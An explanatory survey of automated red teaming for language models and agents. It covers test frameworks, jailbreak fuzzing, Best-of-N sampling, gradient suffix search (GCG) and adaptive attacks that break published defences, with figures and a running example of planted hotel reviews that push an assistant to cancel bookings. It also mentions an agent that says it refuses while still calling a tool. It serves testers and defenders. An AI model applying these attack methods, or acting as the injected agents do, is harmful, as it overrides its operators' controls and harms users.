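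*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security company NVISO, describes how the Promptfoo framework uses plugins to write attacks on particular weaknesses, such as poor access control, and strategies to deliver them. A strategy may reformat the message, or it may hold a conversation and revise the attack after each refusal. The more elaborate strategies cost more because they use many more tokens. A third model, separate from the attacker and the target, grades the answers.

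OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI in its code repository and remains open source. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks software packages, counted 411 Promptfoo releases between May 2023 and the end of May 2026, when the latest version was 0.121.13.

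OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which its customers use to test both its models and its competitors'. There's no sign that this has affected any results, and anyone can inspect the code. Even so, a buyer who wants an independent test of an OpenAI model might prefer to use another company's models to write and grade the attacks, which Promptfoo allows.

The user has to supply the description and the connection, and choose the plugins and strategies. A vague description will probably produce generic attacks. If it doesn't mention that the assistant can cancel reservations, the generator is unlikely to produce attacks that attempt a cancellation.

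### Inspect and evaluations built from scratch

The UK AI Security Institute created Inspect to evaluate language models in general, so it can measure mathematical ability as well as resistance to prompt injection. The *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each sample in the dataset has an input and either an expected answer or guidance for marking. The solver gets a response, using anything from a single call to the model to a long task by an agent with tools. The scorer compares the response with the expected answer or applies the guidance.

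This generality helps with testing agents, because Inspect can run the agent as well as prompt it, run model-written code in a sandbox, and apply rules for approving tool calls. A tester could therefore build a small imitation of the hotel's booking system, plant the review, and score the test by whether a booking disappeared, regardless of what the assistant wrote to the guest.

The drawback is that users have to supply the dataset, solver and scorer themselves unless one of the ready-made evaluations fits. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) mentions more than 200 of these, which mostly suit comparisons between models better than a penetration test of one company's application. That version came out on 26 September 2026, the tenth release that month. The companion library of evaluations has its own numbering and reached *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November. Because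 releases are so frequent, a test record needs both version numbers.

The UK AI Security Institute still maintains Inspect, although its creator, JJ Allaire, has since founded Meridian Labs. According to the Institute, the evaluation group METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect.

### Fixed libraries and generated attacks

A fixed library lets a tester send the same prompts next month. If the success rate drops by more than chance would explain, the target system or the judge must have changed. But a library becomes less useful over time, as benchmarks do, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that defenders may learn to score well against known attacks without getting better at resisting new ones. They also call a fixed set of prompts brittle because it covers so little of what a user could type.

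Generated attacks avoid some of this, since they can refer to the hotel's own rooms, rates and rules. But each run may send different attacks. If the success rate falls from 12% to 6%, the hotel may have fixed something, or the generator may have written weaker attacks. Replacing the model that writes the attacks can also lower the rate, even if nobody changes the target.

Testers can save the generated attacks, then replay them after a fix and also generate a new set, which gives most of the benefit of both methods. PyRIT's memory supports this, and Promptfoo has a category of strategies for regression tests.

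The tools no longer fit neatly into separate categories. In 2024, Garak already had a probe that used a trained attacker model to converse with the target, and it now combines static and adaptive probes. PyRIT began as a kit for custom attacks and now has standard scenarios.

Some newer products let an agent run the whole test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes one from Dreadnode, in which the operator states a goal in ordinary language and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. The paper contrasts this with garak and PyRIT, which an operator has to configure, although its authors have a product to promote. Giskard's *Release Notes* announced something similar on 3 November 2026, with agents that explore a system, build a model of its risks and use that model to attack it. This saves the operator work, but the agent's choice of what to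 test may vary between runs, so the record should include its plan as well as its attacks.

### Several tools on the same models

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research tested whether different frameworks give roughly the same results for the same model, as they would if they measured a property of the model alone. They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval (a Meta tool that focuses on insecure code) against the same four models, using about 5,000 prompts in total. They calculated success rates from each tool's own verdicts, then labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to see how often those verdicts were wrong.

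The success rates for jailbreaks were as follows:

| Tool | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

The estimate for GPT-4o ranges from 8% to 55%, depending on the tool. The tools also rank the models differently. Command R has the highest rate in three rows but nearly the lowest in PyRIT's. The results for insecure or malicious code differ just as much. Garak's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 65% of the time and CyberSecEval's 19.5%, yet GPT-4o was the weakest of the four models only in CyberSecEval's results.

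The tools' success rates are hard to compare because each tool has its own prompts and judge, and the "jailbreak" category pools attacks with different aims. Brokman and colleagues treat garak's high success rates as evidence that its attacks are of higher quality. That seems too generous, because a high rate can also come from easier requests or a lenient judge. By their own measurements, garak's judge could be wrong about success in up to 37% of cases. PyRIT's judge had the smallest errors overall, so PyRIT's lower success rates may be more accurate for the attacks it tried.

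These figures are out of date because the comparison used garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, which have both changed a great deal, and newer models have replaced all four targets. The finding that the tools disagree is more lasting, since nothing in their design requires them to use the same attacks or the same standard of success. Brokman and colleagues suggested that regulators set a minimum accuracy for the judge, and that a scanner whose judge falls below it for a class of weakness shouldn't count as a test for that class, however many prompts it sends.

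The tools are also hard to compare because they cover different things. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* compared garak with a new method for finding weaknesses in a model's abilities, but only 11 of garak's 33 categories were suitable because the new method doesn't deal with jailbreaks.

Running several red-teaming tools is becoming easier. *BlackIce* (2025) describes a container from the software company Databricks that packages several of them in one standard environment, so testers don't have to resolve conflicts between the software each one needs. Testers should still report each tool's results separately, because an average of the four figures for GPT-4o above would be meaningless.

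### PyRIT on agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with OWASP's AI Exchange, assessed how well PyRIT can test agents. The assessors connected it to GPT-4 and to models on Microsoft's Azure service. They considered attacks that claim a higher role for the user, insert false memories, shift the agent's goal or misuse its tools.

Assessors rated PyRIT's coverage of the core work of automated red teaming at over 95%, its support for testing what an agent writes in response to attacks at 80%, and its support for checking what the agent does at only 40%. The last rating is lower because PyRIT reads the model's text and has no built-in view of the agent's tool calls or internal state. All three figures appear to be the assessors' judgements rather than measurements.

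Suppose a guest tries to get the hotel assistant to cancel a stranger's booking. If the assistant writes that it can't do this but calls the cancellation tool anyway, PyRIT would record a refusal. If it announces a cancellation that never took place, PyRIT would probably record a successful attack. To catch these errors, the tester has to collect the tool calls from the agent's own software and give them to the judge.

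The assessors also found that PyRIT tested one target at a time, so it couldn't examine how several agents might mislead each other. It could run long conversations but had no built-in way to detect gradual drift in behaviour. It saved plenty of data but didn't turn it into a finished report.

The assessment's own test plan shows how easily a tester can overlook the main gap. Its tool misuse test sends 20 single messages to an ordinary model endpoint with no tools connected, and the judge checks whether each answer is a refusal. A model that refuses to switch off an imaginary firewall may well behave differently when it can control a real one and a planted document contains an instruction to switch it off.

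The plan also sets a target attack success rate below 5%. With 20 prompts, a single successful attack is 5%, so the system has to resist all of them. But a system with a true rate of 5% would still do that about 36% of the time, so 20 prompts are too few to show that the system meets the target.

Some of the other criticisms are out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance, which used component names from before the July redesign, complained of few ready-made connectors, no official library of attacks and a steep learning curve. Microsoft now lists connectors for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and other providers, as well as browser automation, and the ready-made scenarios and graphical interface should help beginners.

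The assessors' point that PyRIT requires expertise will probably remain true for longer. Someone still has to choose the objectives and the models that write and score the attacks. Many commercial models refuse to write attacks, and those that agree vary in quality. A weak attacker model makes the target look safer than it is. The assessors therefore see PyRIT as a way for skilled testers to do more, with a person investigating its findings.

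### What a clean report means

A clean report means that the judge counted none of these probes as successful against this configuration. The system may still be insecure, and the judge may have missed probes that worked.

In NVISO's trial of Promptfoo, the consultant Tanguy Snoeck tested a chatbot that he had made vulnerable on purpose. The chatbot had three mock tools, for reporting the weather, fetching company documents and sending email. Ordinary users were supposed to have access only to the weather tool, but the software never checked permissions before running a tool. The only safeguard was an instruction to the model about what the user was allowed to do, which worked only if the model followed it.

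Promptfoo's first report gave a pass rate of 93.33%. When Snoeck read the answers, he found one successful attack that the grader had missed, which reduced the rate to 86.66%. Since one case changed the rate by 6.67 percentage points, there must have been 15 cases, of which 13 passed. With a strategy that revised the attacks, the corrected pass rate was 73.3%, or 11 out of 15 if the number of cases was the same. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, so the trial doesn't show that the strategy made the attacks more effective.

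It shows how a system with no access control can pass most of its access control tests. The model usually obeyed the note about permissions, and a report based on the model's answers counted that as a pass. A tester who followed OWASP's advice to bypass the model and send a forbidden request straight to the tools would have found the flaw immediately.

A system can also pass a test because it lacks the ability an attack relies on. In an example from NVIDIA, garak sent encoded instructions to an old version of GPT-3 and to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was much more vulnerable, probably because the old GPT-3 couldn't decode most of the messages. A system that passes could therefore fail after a model upgrade, even if nobody weakened its defences.

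Ordinary faults can also produce false passes. If the connector's login expires halfway through an overnight run, the framework may receive several hundred error messages. A judge that detects successful attacks by keyword would find no match in them and count every one as a pass. Testers should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as all the failures.

Testers can also check the framework on a target that ought to fail. The hotel's testers could copy the assistant, change the copy's system prompt so that it follows any instructions in the reviews, and run the same suite on it. If the copy also gets a clean report, the fault probably lies in the connector, the attacks or the judge, and the testers should find it before relying on the result for the real assistant.

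## Fuzzing with mutated and resampled prompts

Fuzzing is one way to produce the thousands of attacks that a framework can send. Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990 as a method of testing software. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for failures.

### How software fuzzing works

Suppose the hotel's website has a program that resizes the photos guests upload. The tester starts with a few valid photos, called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it by changing or deleting some of its bytes, and runs the program on the result. Most damaged photos produce an error message. Occasionally one crashes the program, often because the program tried to use memory it shouldn't. An attacker may be able to exploit the same bug.

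The operating system reports a crash, so nobody has to interpret the result and the fuzzer can work through millions of inputs unattended. The tester can usually reproduce the crash by running the program on the same file again.

Random changes alone may not test much of the program, because its first check can reject most damaged photos. Many fuzzers therefore record code coverage, meaning which branches of the program each input reaches. If a mutated photo reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the pool of seeds even if nothing crashed. Later mutations start from a photo that already passes the first check, and one of them may pass the second. This is called grey-box fuzzing because it uses some information from inside the program. The OSS-Fuzz service, which uses this method, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 open-source projects, according to *VeriGrey*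 (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

### What changes for a language model

A language model returns fluent text whether an attack works or fails. The fuzzer can't rely on a crash to detect success, so it needs a judge to tell the two outcomes apart.

Branch coverage isn't much use either. A model runs almost the same code for every prompt, and only the numbers passing through it differ. An agent also has ordinary code around the model, but Zhang, Kang and colleagues argue that the agent's distinct behaviours come from the model, so reaching a new branch in the surrounding code is weak evidence that the agent did anything new.

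Mutating random bytes would turn most sentences into nonsense, so many fuzzers use a second language model to rewrite the prompt instead.

Finally, the model's output is random. A prompt that succeeds once may fail the next time, so a saved success isn't as reproducible as a saved crash. The fuzzer may also throw away a good prompt because it happened to fail on its only try.

### GPTFuzzer

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted the loop of AFL, a software fuzzer, to jailbreaks. Its seeds were 77 templates written by people, each with a gap for a forbidden question.

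In each round, the fuzzer selected a template from its pool and had ChatGPT rewrite it, for instance by rephrasing it or merging it with another. It then inserted a question, sent the prompt to the target and used a small classifier to judge the answer. The fuzzer added the new template to the pool if the classifier counted a success and discarded it otherwise.

The fuzzer also has to decide how often to return to templates that have worked before. One standard rule gives each template the score

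*r* + *c* √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

where *r* is the template's average success so far, *n* is how often the fuzzer has selected it, *N* is the total number of rounds and *c* is a constant. The first term favours proven templates and the second favours neglected ones. Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still get stuck on the descendants of one early success, so they used a tree search that spread its effort more widely. In a test on 100 questions, the five best templates it found broke 87% of the questions between them, compared with 81% under the standard rule and 55% when the fuzzer selected templates at random.

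The main target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model that was unusually resistant at the time. The original 77 templates failed on 46 of the 100 questions. The fuzzer then had up to 500 queries for each of those 46, starting from different sets of seeds:

| Seeds | Questions broken | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| The five most effective templates | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| All that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 |
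| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| Only those that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 |

Even failed templates were useful after mutation, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse particular wordings more than the underlying ideas. The table also shows that poor seeds can mislead testers. The target and budget were the same in every row, but a team with poor seeds would have reported that more than half the questions were safe.

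Templates that the fuzzer developed on three models also worked on others. For more than 90% of 100 new questions, at least one of the best five templates succeeded against Claude 2. Against GPT-4, the figure was more than 60%. All these models are long obsolete, but later fuzzers use the same basic loop.

Much of the later work focuses on using fewer queries. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, point out that providers limit how fast customers can send requests and may suspend accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. Their fuzzer uses an open model to estimate which parts of a prompt are likely to cause a refusal, and concentrates its mutations there. This works because different models tend to refuse the same prompts. The fuzzer reached a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than earlier methods. With 25 queries per question, it succeeded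 on 84% of questions against GPT-4o, an old model by then.

### Fuzzing agents

An agent is harder to fuzz through text it retrieves, because the attacker controls only a small part of what the model reads. In the black-box case, the only feedback is whether the attack achieved its final goal. If the hotel assistant ignores a hundred planted reviews, the results don't show which came closest to working.

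Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, dealt with this by testing each attack on many tasks and giving it a bonus if it broke a task that had resisted all earlier attacks. This made the fuzzer more likely to keep such an attack even if its overall success rate was low. The fuzzer's attacks succeeded 71% of the time against an agent based on o3-mini and 70% of the time against one based on GPT-4o, each on a different benchmark. These rates were nearly double those of the benchmarks' own attacks.

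Zhang, Kang and colleagues built VeriGrey, a fuzzer that logs every tool call an agent makes and uses the sequence of calls as a substitute for code coverage. Suppose a planted review fails to get a booking cancelled, but the assistant looks up a stranger's reservation before answering the guest. A black-box fuzzer would record this as an ordinary failure, but VeriGrey would detect the new tool call, keep the review and mutate it further.

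On AgentDojo, VeriGrey had up to 100 runs of the agent for each of 97 user tasks. The figures below are the average share of the attacker's goals that each fuzzer achieved at least once:

| Model behind the agent | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The tool log accounts for only part of this difference, because VeriGrey also rewrites prompts better. On GPT-4.1, removing only the log lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, while removing only the rewriting method lowered it by 26. The log mattered most for the hardest goals, where the rate fell by half without it. The researchers wrote the black-box fuzzer themselves, inspired by AgentVigil, whose code wasn't available to them, so the table doesn't compare the two published tools.

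The most recent targets were versions of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install "skills" written by strangers. The researchers chose ten malicious skills from a public registry. Unmodified, only one of the ten got the assistant to do anything harmful, whichever of three models it used. VeriGrey then had up to 20 runs to improve each skill. Afterwards, ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. Ten hand-picked skills are too few for a precise rate, but the change is too large to be chance. Testing only the original skills would have made all three versions look fairly safe.

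Tool calls are an imperfect substitute for coverage. VeriGrey's log includes the details of each call, so looking up room 12 and then room 14 could count as two new behaviours. More seriously, some attacks need no unusual tool call. If the planted review only gets the assistant to recommend the pancakes, the log may look the same as on a normal day. To record the calls, testers also need access to the agent's code, which the hotel has but an outside researcher usually doesn't.

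*ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a more targeted design. It starts from the tools that could do harm, works backwards to find which other tools can pass data to them, and then tries to make the agent run that chain of tools. For the hotel, it would start from the cancellation tool and might find that review text can reach that tool through the search tool.

### Searching for different kinds of attack

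A fuzzer that searches only for successful prompts may keep finding the same weakness. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by making variety part of the objective. Their method keeps an archive of prompts in a grid of ten harm categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

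In each round, the program takes a prompt from one cell and picks another cell for it. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell's category and style. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The program keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe answer. An attack that began in one category may therefore lead to a success in another. When the researchers prevented prompts from being reused across cells, the method found fewer successful attacks.

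After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked against two less resistant models. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes two later variants. Ferret scores and ranks the candidate prompts, and Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier prompts.

A tester learns more from a full archive than from a hundred successful attacks that may all be similar. The hotel could use rows for the attacker's goals, such as learning staff rates or cancelling a booking, and columns for the points of entry, such as the chat window and guest reviews. An empty row or column would show where the search had found nothing.

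But a full grid can look more varied than it is. The method tells the rewriting model which cell to write for, then puts the prompt in that cell without separately checking that it has the intended style. The same trick could therefore appear in several columns under different names. The success rate doesn't measure this kind of repetition. Samvelyan and colleagues added a filter that rejected any new prompt too similar to the one it came from. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive became far more repetitive because the method reused its best prompts across cells.

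A filled cell shows that at least one attack of roughly that kind works, but not how easy such attacks are to find. An empty cell doesn't show that the combination is safe. The grid also contains only categories that somebody thought of beforehand.

The researchers also used the prompts to train Llama 2 to refuse. The success rate on 300 prompts held back from training fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they repeated the whole search on the improved model, 39% of the new archive's prompts worked, a weakness that replaying the old attacks alone would have missed.

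### Sampling until something works

The simplest method in this family comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). A program makes small random changes to a request, such as changing the capitalisation, and sends the result. It repeats this until the judge finds a harmful answer or the program has used up its *N* attempts. The program keeps no pool of prompts and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones.

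This was enough to make leading models of the time answer most of the 159 requests. With 10,000 attempts per request, the success rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded against Claude only 0.6% of the time. The successes were often luck, since resending a successful text prompt produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time.

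The success rate (ASR) rose with the number of attempts in a regular way, which Hughes and colleagues described as

−log(ASR) = *a N*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. For example, Claude's rate was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. A curve through those two points has *b* ≈ 0.28 and gives about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

Testers could save money by running a short test and using the curve to forecast the results of a longer one. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts, its forecasts for the full runs, which were up to ten times longer, were off by 4.6 percentage points on average across text, images and audio. However, the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable, so testers relying on them would underestimate the risk in those models.

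It may seem odd that the curve rises so slowly. If each attempt at a request has the same chance *p* of success, the request's chance of surviving falls exponentially, by the formula for repeated attempts in the first section. But a set of requests contains easy and hard ones. The easy ones break early and the hard ones remain, so progress slows down. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made this exact by assuming that *p* varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests still unbroken after many attempts is then approximately

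[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break, so the unbroken share falls slowly. When that share is small, it is nearly equal to −log(ASR), so this formula and the earlier one have the same form.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In his data it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share by about a fifth, while with an exponent of 2 they would cut it to a hundredth. If the exponent rises like this, a forecast from a short test will overstate the system's safety, which fits the direction of the errors in the 2024 forecasts.

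He replaced the beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests, fitted it to at most 100 varied prompts per request and predicted the result for 10,000 prompts. On two models, his estimate of the share of requests left unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 using the beta distribution.

Biroli also offers an explanation for why the curve eventually becomes exponential, as Halder and colleagues had reported. Once nearly all of the 400 requests in a set have broken, the curve depends only on the hardest one, and a single request follows an exponential. The change came earlier when he repeated the analysis with smaller sets, so it seems to result from the size of the test set and not from a property of the model.

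His evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of it from random changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't make. A smaller test with altered characters gave similar results. All these forecasts also assume that the attacker keeps using the same method, so they can't predict what happens when someone thinks of a better one.

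The number of attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that their software had been sending one fixed prompt a hundred times to a model with its randomness turned off, which was effectively a single attempt. They recommend counting distinct answers as a check, although a filter that always returns the same refusal will also produce a low count.

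They also give a real example of the problem with rates per attempt. On the same model, one defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and another stopped 95.6%. But with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the first failed on 12 requests and the second on 10, so the first was no better against an attacker who kept trying.

### Where fuzzing breaks down

A fuzzer builds new prompts from the templates its judge marks as successful, including those marked by mistake. In validation, GPTFuzzer's classifier mislabelled 2.7% of acceptable answers as successful attacks. In the test on 100 questions, the fuzzer kept a template if the classifier counted even one of its 100 answers as a success. If errors were independent and equally likely for every answer, a useless template would have had about a 94% chance of getting into the pool. The real chance was probably lower, since a plain refusal is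 easy to recognise, but even a fairly accurate judge can fill a pool with false successes.

In a cybersecurity version of Rainbow Teaming, the automated judge counted every prompt in the archives as successful, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model. One of Biroli's judges overcounted much more on one model, where people checked a sample of the answers it had flagged and considered only 14% harmful. A formula fitted to that judge's verdicts may predict the next 10,000 verdicts very well without measuring how often the model gives harmful answers.

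False successes can also make a system look safer. Best-of-N stops working on a request once an attempt is scored as a success. Hughes and colleagues checked the successes by hand and rejected some, but the program had already stopped trying those requests. The success rate for some models therefore seemed to level off, although further attempts might have succeeded.

Fuzzers also tend to find the same flaw many times. Software testers can group crashes by where in the code the program failed, but successful prompts have no equivalent location to group them by. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer's templates often resembled the human-written ones they came from, and that the tool had difficulty producing new kinds of attack. If the hotel's testers find 200 reviews that trigger a cancellation, they may have found only one missing permission check. They should report what the hotel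 has to fix, and include the 200 reviews only as evidence of how easily an attacker could exploit it.

Fuzzing can also be expensive. The GPTFuzzer experiments used more than 300 million tokens on ChatGPT queries alone. Best-of-N was cheaper at small budgets. Making 100 attempts per request against GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. Agents are more expensive to test because each attempt may involve many calls to the model and its tools. Cost limited VeriGrey's tests of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to 50 runs for each group of five goals.

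The hotel can ask its model provider to lift the usual limits for a test, but this changes what the test measures. If the provider normally suspends an account after 50 suspicious messages, an attacker with one account might never reach a weakness in the model that the test found on its 8,000th attempt. The report should therefore state whether the provider's limits and monitoring were active.

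## Gradient-based suffix search and other adaptive attacks

Most fuzzers use a little feedback from the target, keeping the prompts that worked and building on them. An attacker who studies every reply, or knows which filter checks the messages, can learn much more. An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the target or designs it with knowledge of the defences. A static attack stays the same whatever the target does.

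### Greedy coordinate gradient search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential adaptive attack called greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. The program leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. It then changes the suffix one token at a time to make the model more likely to comply, using the model's own weights to decide which changes to try. The final suffix usually looks like gibberish.

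The search needs a score that improves gradually, because a refusal, like an ignored review, doesn't show which attempt came closest to working. Zou and colleagues therefore chose an opening for the reply, a phrase in which the model agrees to the request, and measured how probable the model considered that opening. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The search minimises the negative logarithm of that product, which is called the loss:

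*L*(*x*) = −log P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₕ | *x*) = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here *x* is everything the model has read, including the suffix, and *y*₁ to *y*ₕ are the tokens of the chosen opening.

Suppose a homework tutor isn't allowed to give answers, and an attacker wants its reply to begin with "Sure, the answer". If the model gives those four tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is about 0.006 and the loss is about 5.0, nearly all of it from the first token. A new suffix that raises only the first token's probability, from 0.01 to 0.5, reduces the loss to about 1.1.

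The method relies on Zou and colleagues' finding that a model that started by agreeing usually went on to answer, so the search targets only the opening of the reply. A complete forbidden answer would be a poor target because many different answers would count as success, and a suffix built for one of them would suit only one request. The drawback is that the loss doesn't measure the rest of the reply, so a judge still has to read it.

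Researchers had already attacked image classifiers by a similar method. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, see whether the classifier's error grows, and continue in the same direction. Tokens are discrete, so a program attacking a language model can't make such gradual changes and has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix has about 10⁴⁷ possible versions. Even a single-token change to one suffix can be made in 500,000 ways, too many to test at every step.

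The gradient narrows them down. It gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Inside the calculation, a token is a list of zeros with a single one in the position of that token. Nobody can type a token that is 1% "pancake", but the mathematics can treat the list as if its values could vary smoothly. One calculation then estimates the effect of every possible replacement at a given position. If *g* is the gradient for that position, replacing token *a* with token *b* changes the loss by approximately

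*g*_b − *g*_a.

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

Computing a gradient requires the weights, so the method works directly only on open models or for a model's own developer. An outsider who wants to attack a closed model has to run the search on an open one and hope that the suffix also works elsewhere, which is called transfer. To improve the odds, Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that lowered the loss for many requests and several open models at once. They then tried the results on 388 new requests:

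| Closed model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These results attracted attention because the attacker had no access to the internals of the closed models. The researchers suggest that the attack may have succeeded against OpenAI's models partly because the search used Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may share ChatGPT's weaknesses. Running the search for longer made some suffixes transfer less well, presumably because they came to fit the open models too closely.

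### The same search on newer models

All of those closed models are obsolete. The search has been less effective against at least one recent open model. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested it on three open models, with GPT-4o as the judge. It succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 39.9% to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 4.0% to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For requests for harmful code, the success rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%.

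Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size. They may be right, but the three models come from three companies that also trained them differently. The researchers kept the searches short to save computing time, and a longer search might have done better on the largest model.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that transfer to closed models had nearly stopped. They used GCG for indirect prompt injection against agents, then took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on other models. The injections worked on larger Qwen models in 22% to 36% of runs. They worked in fewer than 2% of runs on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are no longer the latest. A hotel whose assistant runs on a closed model would learn little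 by testing it with suffixes made on a small open one.

The gradient may also contribute less than the method's name suggests. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the tokens chosen using the gradient with random ones and changed nothing else, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for the original. A gradient describes the loss only very close to the current suffix, so it may no longer be accurate after a whole token is swapped.

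### Attackers that need only replies

Most attackers can't see a closed model's weights, but they can use methods that don't require them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes attempts, scores them, selects the best, and uses what it has learned to propose more. GCG fits this description and uses the gradient to propose attempts. Other attacks use a language model or a person.

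The simplest version resembles PyRIT's attack on Gandalf, in which a language model (the writer) revises each attempt after seeing the reply. Another model usually scores each attempt, for instance from 1 to 10. A planted review that gets the hotel assistant to mention the pancakes but not recommend them might score a 4.

Tree search follows several lines of attack at once. The writer produces variations on each promising attempt, the scoring model ranks them, and the program drops the weakest before the next round. The writer is therefore less likely to use all its attempts refining one poor idea.

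Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the model that writes the attacks after each batch of attempts, making high-scoring attempts more likely. These changes carry over to the next test case, whereas improvements made only by rewriting attempts within a conversation are lost when it ends. The tester needs an attacking model whose weights can be trained, but needs only replies and scores from the target.

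Hofer and colleagues compared tree search with GCG on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, tree search succeeded in about 45% of runs and GCG in about 24%, even though only GCG had access to the model's weights. Searching on one combination took about 0.6 hours with tree search and 1.5 hours with GCG. Against GPT-5, tree search succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs, but one version of the method succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations. The researchers ran four searches per combination and tested each result six times.

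They also measured how much safer a target can look when a weaker model writes the attack. A single injection that GPT-5 wrote to work across many tasks succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B and 4.7% against GPT-5. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injection, the rates were 10.7% and 0.4%.

The models writing the injections sometimes refused, as many commercial models do. Some refusals were correctly formatted injections that warned the target not to trust them. These would appear as failed attacks in a summary of results, so a tester who didn't read the attempts might credit the target's defences.

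### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used these methods to retest 12 published defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the original tests had been too easy, because designers often reuse old attacks or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to their defence.

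They prepared four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and manual attacks by people. For each defence, they chose the attacks they expected to work best.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
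| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
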